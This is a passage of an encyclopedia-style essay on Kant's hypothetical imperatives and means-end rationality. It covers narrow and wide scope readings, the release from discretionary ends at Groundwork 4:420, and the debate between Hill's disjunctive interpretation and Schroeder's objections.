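# Hypothetical imperatives: taking the necessary means or giving up the end

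## Ends, necessary means and the ways out of a conflict between them

Immanuel Kant used the term "hypothetical imperative" for a command of reason to do something as a means to an end that one wills or may will. Philosophers now discuss much of the same subject as instrumental rationality, which a person shows when she adopts suitable means to her ends. Most of them count it as part of being rational in action, but they agree much less about what it requires of someone who has an end and is unwilling to take the means. Perhaps she has to take the means, or perhaps she can give up the end instead.

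A swimmer intends to race tomorrow and believes that she must register online to do so, but she does not intend to register. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero (2023) adds details that rule out an innocent excuse. The swimmer has held the intention and the belief for some time, and other people have pointed both out to her and given her time to think. Registration is about to close, so she cannot leave it until later. Brunero, like many who write on the subject, considers her irrational, and one can agree without knowing whether the race is worth swimming.

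### Ends, intentions and means

An end here is something a person intends to bring about, not merely something she wants. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. She will fail to take the means to one of the things she wants, but there is nothing wrong with having conflicting desires. If she intends to work on the paper and will not take the means to doing so, however, she does seem irrational, and it would also be irrational of her to intend both. An intention settles a question that desires can leave open. Bratman, a philosopher of action who calls us "planning creatures", notes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally.

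Intending is also different from approving. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) denies that anyone is under a genuine requirement to take the means to ends she merely desires, but he also observes that people put great skill into plans they themselves think dubious, such as procrastinating. So a swimmer who merely likes the thought of a race can rationally ignore the registration page, but one who has decided to race cannot, even if she thinks the decision was foolish.

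Sergio Tenenbaum bases instrumental rationality on intentional action, and so on the ends a person is already pursuing. Brunero objects that the swimmer may have decided to swim the race without having looked up directions or packed her gear, and that she may never do either. One reply, which Brunero draws from Tenenbaum's own work, is that actions can have gaps. A person baking a cake who stops to check on the cat is still baking a cake, so perhaps the swimmer's pursuit of the race has simply begun with a gap. Brunero answers that a gap needs other actions around it, and there are none if she never does anything towards the race. He seems right about this, and the usual definition of the fault accordingly starts from intention.

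Means are things a person does or decides, not the tools she uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the term for anything that may help to bring an end about. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the room to light up. It can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or meet a precondition of it, as registering for an event does for attending. A means is *necessary* if the person will not achieve the end without it.

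Brunero's example shows why the requirement is restricted to necessary means. Someone intends to give money to a charity and knows she can do so by posting a cheque or leaving cash in the donation box. She intends to post the cheque and does not intend to use the box. She is not being irrational, so rationality cannot require people to intend every sufficient means to their ends. Choosing among sufficient means is less straightforward. In Way's example, flying is the best way for a traveller to get from London to Paris, but she may sensibly take a more roundabout route if it lets her visit friends.

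### The incoherence, stated exactly

The swimmer's condition goes by the name of means-end incoherence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, with E for the end, M for the means and *t* for a single moment, a person is incoherent in this way if, at *t*:

1. she intends to E;
2. she believes that she will E only if she intends, at *t*, to M; and
3. she does not intend, at *t*, to M.

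The second condition has to be more complicated than "she believes M to be necessary" because of two kinds of case.

The first case is a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do so without causing pain. She does not seem to have to intend the pain, because she believes that she will cause it whether she intends it or not. But she has to intend to use her instruments, since she is unlikely to pull the tooth by accident. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, handles this by splitting the belief in two. The person believes that the end will come about only if the means does, and that the means will come about only if she intends it. His example is the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she must be awake at six to do so. She also intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway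 and can be rational without intending to be awake then. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports an overwhelming consensus about cases of this kind and knows of nobody who disagrees.

The other case is a student beginning a doctorate who intends to earn the degree. She believes that, once she has finished the dissertation, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She has no such intention today, and it is hard to see why she should if she can trust herself to form it when the day comes. So the relevant belief has to be that intending the means *now* is necessary. This is why the closing registration window matters in the swimmer's case. With a week left, the swimmer might be in the student's position. Brunero also allows a grace period, because changing one's mind takes time, though he doubts that anyone can say how long it is.

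With both refinements, the fault is much narrower than "not taking the means to one's ends", and the philosopher Joseph Raz has remarked that people may seldom have the opportunity to commit it. Cases of uncertainty also remain unresolved. Suppose a man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but thinks there is a very small chance that he could make it by bicycle. He believes the theft is necessary without being certain of it. One might argue that he may still intend to arrive on time or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that he may have punctuality as an aim but not as an intention. The swimmer's case raises no such difficulty if she is sure about the entry rules.

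She can resolve the conflict in three ways, one for each condition. She can intend to register, give up the end of racing, or stop believing that she has to register, say because a friend on the organising committee tells her that the club will take entries at the poolside. Any of these removes the incoherence, but she may still be at fault in another way. If she talks herself out of the belief because the online form is tedious, she is guilty of wishful thinking. Her belief about the entry rules should rest on the evidence, and when it plainly shows that she has to register, her remaining options are to register or give up the race.

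### What rationality requires and what there is reason to do

So far the complaint against the swimmer has been that her attitudes clash. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes this kind of complaint from another. *Structural* rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes cohere. *Substantive* rationality concerns whether she responds to her reasons, the considerations that count for or against what she does, intends or believes. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes, but she has strong reasons not to make the bet. To judge whether it is sensible for a person to aim at medical school, we would have to know about her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. We need none of that to see the fault in someone who intends to go, believes that she must sit the entrance exam and does not intend to sit it.

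A person can have some reason to do something even when she ought not to do it, because there are stronger reasons against it. In most of this literature, "ought" refers to what the balance of reasons supports.

A person can coherently intend to do something that he ought not to do, and can act against a reason without being irrational. Suppose a madman intends to start a nuclear war and knows that he will do so only if he intends to press a certain button. He is coherent if he intends to press it. Few people would conclude that he ought to press it, although a theory on which reasons come from a person's strongest desires may imply that he should. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome 2007) describes a diner whose fish contains salmonella, though she has no sign that anything is wrong with it. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational when she eats it.

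In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way describes a person at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line for it, but does not intend to stand in line. She is irrational even if she ought not to be at the fair at all, so the principle that explains her irrationality cannot depend on there being a good reason for the end.

Broome uses the word "requirement" in a deliberately thin sense. A requirement sets a standard by which one can be correct or incorrect, and whether anyone has a reason to meet that standard is a further question. The law requires people to drive within the speed limit, grammar requires a verb to agree with its pronoun, and convention requires a person to offer her right hand when she means to shake hands. Catholicism requires abstinence from meat on Fridays, and one can grant that this is the rule while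 asking whether there is any reason to follow it. Broome treats the same question about rationality as open. In *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)* (1999), he warned other philosophers against confusing requirements with reasons, but by 2005 he was admitting that he himself had carelessly written "ought" where he meant only that rationality requires something.

### Two places for the word "requires"

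There is considerable agreement that a means-end incoherent person violates some requirement, but much less about which one. I(E) means "she intends to E", and I(M) means "she intends to M". B stands for her means-end belief that she will E only if she now intends to M. R( ) means "rationality requires of her that", and the arrow means "if … then". The two main candidates for the requirement contain the same pieces in a different order.

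**Narrow scope.** If she intends to E and has the means-end belief, then rationality requires her to intend to M.

[I(E) and B] → R( I(M) )

**Wide scope.** Rationality requires of her that, if she intends to E and has the means-end belief, then she intends to M.

R( [I(E) and B] → I(M) )

"Scope" refers to how much of the sentence falls under R. In the narrow formula R governs a single intention. In the wide one it governs the whole conditional, and a conditional of this simple logical kind is false in only one situation, when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is not. So the wide formula prohibits one combination of attitudes and nothing else:

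R( not [I(E) and B and not I(M)] )

That is the same as requiring her to satisfy at least one item on a short list:

R( not I(E), or not B, or I(M) )

The list is the swimmer's three ways out.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip identify two differences between the formulas, though they discuss a related requirement, to intend what one believes one ought to do. The first difference is symmetry. On the wide formula, the swimmer complies equally well by intending to register, giving up the race or losing the belief. On the narrow formula, she complies only by intending to register. If she gives up the race, the "if" part is no longer true of her, so the requirement lapses without being met. Defenders of the wide formula like the symmetry because it can be perfectly rational to abandon a misguided end. Their opponents reply that abandoning an end merely because one does not intend to take the means seems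 to be worse reasoning than taking them.

The other difference is what logicians call detachment. From the narrow formula and the facts that the swimmer intends to race and has the belief, it follows, with no condition attached, that rationality requires her to intend to register. This does not follow from the wide formula and the same facts. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if she won the race, she finished it. But even if she did win, it does not follow that she finished of necessity, since she might have got cramp in the second length. Broome holds that the step from a reason to satisfy a conditional to a reason to do what its "then" part describes is just as faulty, and someone who wants to make that step needs to argue for it.

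Detachment hardly seems to matter when the end is as harmless as a race, but it can have unwelcome results. In the encyclopedia article, Way gives the example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes that she can do so only by cheating in the exam. Under the narrow formula, rationality requires her to intend to cheat. If people ought to do what rationality requires of them, then she ought to intend to cheat merely because she intends to pass. Philosophers call this result bootstrapping. One can avoid it by rejecting the narrow formula, or by keeping the formula and denying that rational requirements always give people reasons. The wide formula allows the student to give up on passing instead, but it does not settle whether she should, just as it does not settle whether the swimmer should register or stay at home.

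## Kant on hypothetical imperatives and release from a purpose, 1785 to 1797

Kant would probably have allowed the swimmer to give up the purpose and stay at home. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published in 1785 and revised the next year, he says that we can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the purpose behind it. He says this in passing, to contrast such imperatives with the moral law, and he limits it to "discretionary" purposes. He also thought that people have at least one non-discretionary end, their own happiness, and by 1797 he was arguing that morality obliges them to have two more.

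Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, whose page numbers most translations print in the margin. The remark about release is at 4:420 (volume 4, page 420). It depends on definitions that Kant begins to give eight pages earlier.

### Who needs an imperative

Kant writes that things in nature behave according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law (4:412). He calls this capacity a will and equates it with practical reason. If reason alone always settled what a being did, that being would do whatever it saw to be good. But human beings are also moved by inclinations, which do not always agree with reason, so a person can see that an action is necessary and still not do it. Kant calls the relation between reason's laws and such a will "necessitation" (4:413). A principle that necessitates a will is a command of reason, and an imperative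 is the formula of that command, which always contains an "ought".

There are therefore no imperatives for God. A holy will falls under the same laws of the good as ours, but it follows them by its own nature, so "the 'ought' is out of place here", as Kant writes in Mary Gregor's translation. Human beings may fail to do a good action because they do not know that it is good. They may also know this and still act on a contrary policy, or "maxim". The swimmer has read the entry rules and knows what the race requires of her.

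This commits Kant to the condition that an imperative makes sense only for someone who can disobey it, and that condition creates a problem a few pages later.

### Skill, prudence and morality

At 4:414 Kant contrasts hypothetical imperatives with categorical ones, which present an action as necessary in itself. He then divides the hypothetical ones using terms from logic. A principle is "problematic" if its purpose is only possible, and "assertoric" if people actually have that purpose. The categorical imperative depends on no purpose, and Kant calls it "apodictic", by which he usually means necessary.

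Possible purposes give rise to rules of skill. These rules are unlimited in number, since a rational being might make a purpose of anything within its powers, and Kant thinks that every science has a practical part made up of problems and directions for solving them. Whether the purpose is good is irrelevant to these rules. At 4:415 Kant compares a physician who wants to cure his patient with a poisoner who wants to be sure of killing his victim. Their precepts have equal worth, he writes, "insofar as each serves perfectly to bring about his purpose". Kant is rating the precepts only as directions, so the comparison does not show that the poisoner ought to follow his. Kant then turns to parents, who have their children learn a great many things because they cannot know what the children will want in later life. He complains that, in their concern to do this, parents commonly neglect the children's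 judgement about which ends are worth having.

Counsels of prudence concern happiness, an end that Kant believes everyone actually has. Prudence here is the insight to unite all one's purposes for one's own lasting advantage. Its counsels apply to everyone but are still hypothetical, because they recommend an action only as a means. Moral commands apply whatever a person is pursuing.

At 4:416 Kant writes that these principles also differ in how they necessitate the will. His word for "difference", *Ungleichheit*, can also mean "inequality". In a note to his translation, Allen Wood suggests that Kant may have a ranking in mind, in which morality overrides prudence and prudence overrides skill. If Wood is right, prudence can be a ground for dropping a purpose as well as for pursuing one. For example, a swimmer with a bad shoulder might have every technical reason to register for a race and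 still do better to give up the race.

### "Whoever wills the end"

Kant next asks how all these imperatives are possible (4:417), meaning how we can make sense of the necessitation they express, not how anyone carries them out. He thinks rules of skill need no special discussion on this point. Anyone who wills an end, he writes, also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He says this proposition is analytic as far as the willing goes.

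For Kant, a judgement is analytic when the concept of its subject contains its predicate. "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because a bachelor is by definition an unmarried man. A synthetic judgement adds something that the subject concept does not contain.

Kant supports the claim by arguing that to will an object is to think of it as my effect, and so already to think of myself as its cause, someone who uses means. If I also know that only one action will produce the effect, then thinking of the effect as something I can bring about by that action and thinking of myself as taking that action to produce it are "one and the same thing".

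Kant's example is dividing a line into two equal parts, which requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. We can learn this only from geometry, whose propositions Kant regards as synthetic. But once I know that drawing the arcs is the only way, it is analytic that if I "fully" will to divide the line, I also will to draw them. This knowledge plays the same role as the means-end belief in the modern definition of incoherence. Without it, someone could will to divide the line without thinking of arcs.

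The argument seems to prove too much. If willing to race contained willing to register as "bachelor" contains "unmarried", then a woman who did not will to register would not be willing to race either, just as a married man is not a bachelor. She would have no inner conflict to criticize. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, notes that Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, likes to press this objection. If nobody can will an end without willing the means, it makes no sense to say that anybody *ought* to will the means. Kant cannot easily dismiss this, because he himself says that an "ought" is only for wills that may fail to comply.

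Kant presumably added the words about reason's decisive influence to leave room for failure. On that reading, the proposition describes how people will when reason is in control, and in the swimmer's case it is not. But Kant says that the imperative extracts the concept of the necessary actions "merely from the concept of a volition of this end", and it is not obvious that anything about reason's influence can be derived from that concept. An analysis of willing might well show that the swimmer sees herself as the future cause of her own race, but it would take more to show that she is unreasonable if she stops there. The word "fully" does not help much. If only people who will the end half-heartedly fail to will the means, the complaint against the swimmer is that she is half-hearted, and Kant has given no argument that she should not be.

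Schroeder proposes that the concept of willing an end contains the idea that one *ought* to will the means, while Korsgaard finds a practical contradiction in willing the end without the means. Neither formulation is Kant's. Kant's argument is stronger as an account of how an end differs from a wish. In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that a desire one can act on is choice if one is conscious of having the power to produce its object, and is otherwise a mere wish. A person can wish for a bisected line without picking up a compass, but if she wills one, she already thinks of herself as the person who draws it.

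Kant was satisfied with this result and extended it to prudence. If we could name the means to happiness with certainty, he says at 4:419, the imperative to take them would be analytic too, since in both cases the imperative commands the means "for him who wills the end". He finds moral imperatives harder to explain. In a footnote at 4:420, he calls them synthetic because they connect an action directly with the will of a rational being, rather than deriving the willing of that action from something else the person already wills. Hypothetical imperatives are easy to understand, he thinks, because they can always be derived from an earlier act of will.

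### Release at 4:420

If the means are necessary because we will the end, they should stop being necessary when we stop willing it. Kant draws this consequence almost at once, while explaining why only the categorical imperative can be called a practical law. Other imperatives are principles of the will but not laws, because whatever we must do merely to achieve a discretionary purpose is in itself contingent. He writes that "we can always be released from the precept if we give up the purpose", whereas an unconditional command leaves the will no discretion to do the opposite.

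Kant has just given an example of this contrast. The rule that we ought not to make deceitful promises sounds categorical, but he worries at 4:419 that it may be disguised advice not to make a lying promise lest it come to light and destroy our credit. Both versions prohibit the same lie. But a man who is leaving the country for good and has stopped caring about his credit would be free of the prohibition if it were only advice, whereas a moral command would still bind him.

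A person is released from the precept only if she actually gives up the purpose, not if she loses heart in front of the registration form while still meaning to race. At 4:420 Kant says only that the precept no longer binds someone who gives up the end. He does not say that a person who refuses the means is commanded to give up the end. Since the 1970s, his interpreters have disagreed about whether he thought reason commands everyone either to take the means or to give up the end.

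Kant does not say what giving up a purpose involves, or whether it is ever difficult. Giving up a purpose of skill seems simple enough, since such purposes are optional to begin with. A child whose parents had him taught geometry may never want to bisect a line, and if he takes up geometry as a hobby, he can give it up again. The word "discretionary" suggests that Kant had such purposes in mind, since he uses it at 4:415 for the ends that children might later have.

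### Happiness

Happiness, by contrast, is a purpose that Kant says we can safely presuppose in all finite rational beings, who have it "by a natural necessity". In the 1785 edition he wrote that it belongs to a human being's "nature". According to Wood's notes, in 1786 he changed this to "essence" and added that we can presuppose the purpose *a priori*, that is, without consulting experience. Both changes make happiness look less like an end that a person could give up.

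Schroeder offers a simpler account of why the counsels of prudence apply to everyone and are still hypothetical. An agent's happiness, he says, is whatever would fulfil her ends, so she acts for her happiness whenever she takes the means to any of them. On this account, a person who abandons one end only changes what her happiness consists in. But Kant himself appeals to human nature, and he describes happiness as a maximum of well-being, now and in every future condition, which sounds like more than fulfilling one's ends.

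If nobody can give up happiness, nobody can gain release from its precepts in the way Kant describes at 4:420. Yet he thinks that these precepts cannot, strictly speaking, command at all, because nobody can say definitely what happiness is. A man who wills riches may bring anxiety, envy and intrigue on himself. Knowledge may only show him evils that he cannot avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. Even good health can lead people into excesses that a weak constitution would have prevented. Knowing what will make a person truly happy would take omniscience, so reason can only recommend what experience shows to promote well-being on average, such as diet, thrift, courtesy and restraint (4:418).

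So there is room to manoeuvre within the end, even though there is no way out of it. At 4:399 Kant describes a man with gout who decides to eat and drink what he likes and put up with the pain. By his own calculation he is not giving up the enjoyment of the present for a happiness in health that may never arrive. He has dropped health as a purpose, or at least moved it well down the list, and the doctor's rules lose their hold on him to that extent. He has not given up happiness, and it was for the sake of happiness that he reached for the bottle. (Kant does not think that this settles what he should do. There remains a law, he says, to promote one's happiness from duty and not from inclination.)

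It is a little odd that Kant's firmest hypothetical imperatives, such as the one about the two arcs, serve ends people can drop at will, while the end they cannot drop gives them only rules of thumb.

### The correction at 20:200

Kant returned to these distinctions in the First Introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, which he wrote before that work appeared in 1790 and then left unpublished. In a footnote (20:200), he corrects what he calls an error in the *Groundwork*. He had said there that imperatives of skill command only on the condition of possible, or problematic, ends, and had called them problematic imperatives. He now says that this expression contains a contradiction and that he should have called them "technical" imperatives, or imperatives of art. He had already offered "technical" as an alternative in the *Groundwork* (4:416).

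Kant does not spell out the contradiction. Perhaps he meant that an imperative presents an action as necessary, so the imperative cannot itself be merely possible. Schroeder suggests that a purpose nobody has does not yet give rise to an imperative, and that we can only suppose what reason would command if someone adopted it. He treats the footnote as evidence for his own interpretation of Kant. The footnote might seem weak evidence because it comes from a discarded introduction, but Schroeder answers that Kant afterwards used "technical" almost uniformly and avoided "hypothetical".

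The discussion around the footnote fits Schroeder's suggestion fairly well. Kant argues there that rules of skill differ from theoretical propositions in form but not in content. The problem of how long to make the arms of a lever so that a given force will balance a given weight looks practical, but its solution contains only the theoretical proposition that the lengths are in inverse proportion to the force and the weight. He considers a separate science of "practical geometry" absurd for the same reason. It seems to follow that an engineer who no longer wants to balance the weight knows as much about levers as before, and has lost only the purpose that required her to act on that knowledge.

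In the same footnote Kant also counts the imperatives of prudence as technical, but he keeps a special name for them, "pragmatic". He says happiness is an actual and "even subjectively necessary" end, not a "merely arbitrary" one. Rules of skill take the end as known and give only the way to achieve it, but someone trying to be happy must also work out what happiness consists in. If "arbitrary" refers to the same purposes here as "discretionary" does at 4:420, Kant never meant to suggest that we could give up happiness as a purpose.

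### Ends that are also duties

Kant published the *Metaphysics of Morals* in two parts. The part on right probably appeared in January 1797, and the part on virtue appeared that August, according to Wood (2012) in *The metaphysics of morals (1797)*. In the introduction to the part on virtue, which Thomas Abbott translated as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant claims that every action has an end, and that nobody can have an end without himself making the object of his choice into one. He concludes that having an end is "an act of the freedom of the agent" and not an effect of nature.

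Kant makes a related claim in the general *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*. No external legislation can cause a person to adopt a purpose, he says, because adopting one is an internal act of the mind. The law may still command outward actions that serve that purpose. For example, a court can make a father pay for his daughter's schooling, but it cannot make him adopt her education as his purpose.

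These claims are about having and adopting ends, and Kant does not mention giving ends up. But if an end is mine only because I have made it mine, presumably I can also drop it. The claim about freedom would then explain why release is "always" open to people with discretionary purposes.

Kant does not let people give up every end they like. He argues that some ends are also duties, and he names two, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. According to the abstract of *The Doctrine of Virtue as a Doctrine of Ends*, a commentary on these pages, he holds that without such ends there could be no doctrine of morals. A duty of this kind commands the end itself, not just the means to an end that the person happens to have. The release described at 4:420 does not apply here, because the duty forbids giving up the purpose.

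Kant had used two of the same cases in the *Groundwork*. At 4:423 he describes a man in comfortable circumstances who would like to neglect his talents. Kant replies that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his capacities, since they serve him for all sorts of possible purposes. Another man is doing well and sees no reason to help people who are not. Kant says that this man's will would conflict with itself if he made his refusal to help a universal law, because he may sometimes need help himself. Both arguments depend on what a rational being has to will, whatever he feels like pursuing.

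Obligatory ends leave some latitude too, since Kant describes ethical duties as duties of "indeterminate" obligation. Suppose our swimmer develops her abilities by swimming. She can skip the race, or give up the sport and learn the cello, and the precept about registering then no longer applies to her, as with anyone else. She is also able to decide against developing any ability at all, since having ends is up to her, but she would be doing wrong. Happiness is different because Kant held in 1785 that people cannot help having it as an end, so the question of whether they may give it up does not arise.

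That position is hard to reconcile with what Kant wrote in 1797. If having any end is an act of freedom and not an effect of nature, it would follow that nobody has happiness as an end by natural necessity. One could reply that nature supplies only the longing for happiness, and that a person still has to choose whether to act on it. This fits the *Groundwork*'s account of duty, on which someone can act from respect for the law even if doing so "infringes upon all my inclinations" (4:401). But at 4:415 Kant presupposed a purpose that everyone actually has, and a longing that a person has not chosen to act on is not an end in his 1797 sense.

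## The disjunctive reading of Kant and its critics since 1973

In his 1973 article "The Hypothetical Imperative", Thomas Hill attributed to Kant the view that reason commands people to take the necessary means or give up the end. Kant never states this command, but Hill's interpretation has been dominant for most of the time since. Its critics think it clashes with several things Kant does write. Its defenders answer that without the option of giving up the end, reason would command a poisoner to take the means necessary to poison his victim.

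### Hill's general principle

Kant's ethics contains many categorical imperatives, such as the one against lying promises, and also *the* Categorical Imperative, the general principle behind them. In *hypothetical imperatives*, Schroeder (2012) describes Hill as finding the same pattern in the hypothetical case. A particular hypothetical imperative applies to people with a particular end. For example, if you aim to graduate, you ought to attend your classes. Hill puts a single Hypothetical Imperative behind all of these, which applies to every rational agent whatever her ends are. Schroeder's earlier paper quotes it as telling everyone to "take the necessary means or else give up the end".

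The swimmer's case shows how one would derive a particular imperative from the general principle. Everyone ought to take the necessary means to an end or give up the end. Nobody can swim tomorrow's race without registering. So the swimmer ought to register or give up the race, but it does not follow that she ought to register. Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, points out that an imperative derived from this universal principle must also apply to everyone. The requirement to register or give up the race therefore applies even to people who have no intention of racing, and who comply without trying.

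Hill's evidence comes from 4:417, where Kant says that whoever wills the end wills the means, so far as reason has decisive influence. Kant also speaks of an imperative that commands people to will the means, and he holds that nothing is a command if nobody can disobey it. Hill concluded that the sentence at 4:417 describes fully rational people and that for the rest of us it becomes an "ought". H. J. Paton had reasoned in much the same way in 1947, but he concluded that anyone who wills the end ought to will the means, while Hill also allows people to comply by giving up the end.

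Hill ends the article with a paradox. He writes that both of Kant's great principles require a person to follow through on what he himself wills, so we could sum up practical reason as "Do what you will." The blogger KBJ (2009), who reprints the passage, points out that this differs from "Do what you want". The difference helps Hill, because a swimmer who gives up the race may still want to swim it, but she no longer wills it and so has nothing left to follow through on.

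### The poisoner's orders

Paton's version implies that someone with a wicked end ought to take the means to it, which is a problem. Under this version, the poisoner of 4:415, who wills his victim's death, ought to measure out the dose. Schroeder's example is an axe-murderer, who ought to sharpen his axe, stake out his victims and eventually attack one of them. This is the same bootstrapping as in the case of the student who cheats, but the harm is greater.

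If the Hypothetical Imperative simply commanded the necessary means, it would command a poisoner to give the dose his plan requires. This would be a problem for most moral philosophers, but it is worse for Kant. He holds that wrong actions are contrary to reason, so reason would both command and forbid the dose. A disjunctive command removes the conflict, because the poisoner can comply by abandoning his plan, as morality already demands. Hill's principle also handles good ends that require terrible means. In a case Lee borrows from the ethics literature, a rescuer can save dying patients only by taking a healthy person's organs. On Hill's reading, the rescuer complies with the Hypothetical Imperative by giving up on saving them.

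Stephen Darwall adopted the same reading in his book *Impartial Reason* (1983). He wrote that a hypothetical imperative, taken strictly, leaves a person the choice of taking the means or abandoning the end. He also wrote that such a principle transfers the force of reasons from ends to means. If a person has good reason to be healthy, some of that reason's force passes to exercising. The poisoner has no good reason for his end, so it gives him no reason to administer the dose.

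Schroeder observes that this motive for wanting Kant to have held the disjunctive view comes from outside the text. Kant mentions the poisoner without any sign of worry. Interpreters may reasonably prefer a reading that saves a philosopher from an absurdity, but that preference supports the disjunctive reading only if Kant had no other way to avoid the absurdity, and Schroeder thinks Kant had one.

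### Complying and escaping

Schroeder's later paper distinguishes complying with a law from escaping it, which suggests that 4:420, where Kant says that giving up the purpose releases us from the precept, supports Hill's reading less than one might expect. In New York, Schroeder says, it is illegal to turn right at a red light. A New York driver who waits for green complies with that law. A driver in Cairo who turns right on red does not violate it, but he does not comply with it either, because the New York legislature has no jurisdiction over him. A New Yorker can therefore avoid breaking the law by waiting or by leaving the state, but only waiting counts as complying with it.

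On the disjunctive reading, the swimmer who gives up the race complies with what reason requires, whereas on a narrow-scope reading the requirement no longer applies to her. Kant's word at 4:420 is "released", and obeying a command does not release anyone from it, so the remark is, if anything, evidence against Hill's reading. A defender could reply that Kant is talking only about the particular precept, "register", and that the general principle still applies to the swimmer after she gives up. That reply is consistent with the passage, but it means that the passage no longer supports a general principle at all.

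Schroeder also sets aside a trivial version of the disjunctive view. Everybody can agree that the swimmer will not do all she ought unless she registers or drops the race. In the same weak sense, a woman who has promised to post a letter will not do all she ought unless she posts it or burns it. This is true simply because she ought to post it, and burning it would not keep her promise. Hill's reading is controversial only if it means that dropping the end is itself a way of doing what reason commands, which is how his followers have understood it.

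A smaller textual worry concerns the capital letters in "the Hypothetical Imperative". According to Schroeder, Kant never unambiguously refers to "the" hypothetical imperative as a single principle. Hill twice cites one passage, but it comes from the second half of a long German sentence whose first half mentions the imperative of prudence and the technical imperative, so the phrase most naturally refers to whichever of those two is in question. Schroeder himself says that not much should depend on this.

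### The contrast at 4:419

The first of the three objections in Schroeder's 2005 paper is that Hill's principle does not fit the *Groundwork*'s central contrast between moral and hypothetical imperatives. At 4:419 Kant says that only the possibility of the moral imperative calls for a solution, because its necessity does not rest on any presupposition, "as was the case with the hypothetical imperatives". But Hill's principle does not rest on a presupposition either, since it holds for the swimmer, the poisoner and even a hermit with hardly any ends.

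An imperative can hold for everyone without being categorical, as the counsels of prudence do because they serve an end that everyone has. Schroeder argues that Hill's principle cannot be explained in this way. The principle is meant to explain how having an end can ever result in an "ought", so it cannot itself depend on anyone's having an end, and must be categorical in Kant's sense. But Kant holds that analysing the concept of willing is enough to show how hypothetical imperatives are possible, and that no analysis can do this for a categorical imperative. If every hypothetical imperative depends on a categorical one, these claims cannot both be true. Lee adds that Kant speaks at 4:421 of a "single categorical imperative", the one about universal law, and Hill's principle is not equivalent to it.

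Hill anticipated the difficulty. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) quotes a passage in which he grants that any fully rational person would follow his principle and that establishing it requires no premises about what human beings desire. He still calls the principle hypothetical, because he defines an imperative as hypothetical if it supports particular prescriptions for a person only together with premises about that person's ends. His principle supports no particular prescription for the swimmer, for example, without the premise that she intends to race.

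The definition may be too broad. Kant's standard example of a moral rule is that one ought not to make a promise one does not intend to keep. To conclude from this rule that a particular borrower ought not to promise repayment, we must add that he does not intend to repay, which is at least close to a fact about his ends. Yet nobody would call the rule hypothetical for that reason.

Rippon (2014), in *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?*, defends Hill's side against all three of Schroeder's objections. In answer to one of them, as Lee reports it, he argues that a wide-scope imperative is hypothetical because it *guides* only people who have the end. Someone who doesn't want big muscles can ignore the imperative either to exercise or to give up the end of building them. Lee replies with the example of a man who hates exercise and knows he will never do any. After considering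 the imperative, the man takes care never to make big muscles his end, so it has guided someone who never had that end.

The example is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the imperative were narrow, so that anyone who willed to build muscle would have to exercise. The man would have much the same motive to avoid that end, just as a motorist who loves turning right on red has a motive to avoid New York City, which generally bans it. Rippon's stronger difficulty is that at 4:419 Kant was asking where the necessity of an imperative comes from, not writing about guidance. On the wide-scope view, that necessity still comes from a principle that presupposes no end.

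Jean Hampton wrote in *The Authority of Reason* (1998) that we must construe Kant's position, "contra his explicit wishes", so that hypothetical imperatives are no easier to understand than categorical ones. In her view, both have "the same mysterious objectivity". She argued that the force of a hypothetical imperative depends partly on a prior categorical imperative that helps to define instrumental rationality.

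Although Hampton's position is weaker as an interpretation of Kant, it gives her a useful argument in moral philosophy. Many people find it obvious that one should take the means to one's ends, but doubt that morality binds anyone who does not care about it. If Hampton is right, they have already accepted one command that holds regardless of what a person wants, so they need a special reason to reject others. Lee says this pattern of argument is common among philosophers who follow Kant, but objects that it is not Kant's own.

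Korsgaard now takes a similar view, in an article that a Belgrade journal accepted in February 2025. She agrees with Hill that all rational beings ought to take the means to the ends they will, but not that this general principle is hypothetical. In her view, Kant drew his contrast by wrongly comparing "you ought to exercise", which applies only to people who will to be healthy, with "you ought to make only promises which you intend to keep". Had he considered the whole sentence, "if you will to be healthy, then you ought to exercise", he would have seen that it applies to everyone with a body like ours. On her account, the two general principles then have the same status, and the special problem about the moral one disappears.

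Korsgaard's comparison is fair, but a sentence can be true of everyone without requiring anything of everyone. "If you drive in New York, you must not turn right on red" is true of people in Cairo but requires nothing of them there. Schroeder makes the corresponding point about Kant: a narrow-scope conditional states when people come under a requirement but is not itself one. On the question of interpretation, Hampton and Korsgaard both concede what Schroeder set out to show, since they keep the general principle by correcting Kant at 4:419.

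### Ends people have and ends they might have

Schroeder's second objection is that the disjunctive reading leaves no purpose for Kant's division of hypothetical imperatives into assertoric ones, whose end people actually have, and problematic ones, whose end is merely possible. Kant also drew this division in lectures from about the same period, recorded by his student Mrongovius. On the disjunctive reading, the swimmer ought either to register or not to have racing as an end, whether or not she has decided to race. On a narrow-scope reading, she did not have to register before she decided to race, but afterwards she ought to.

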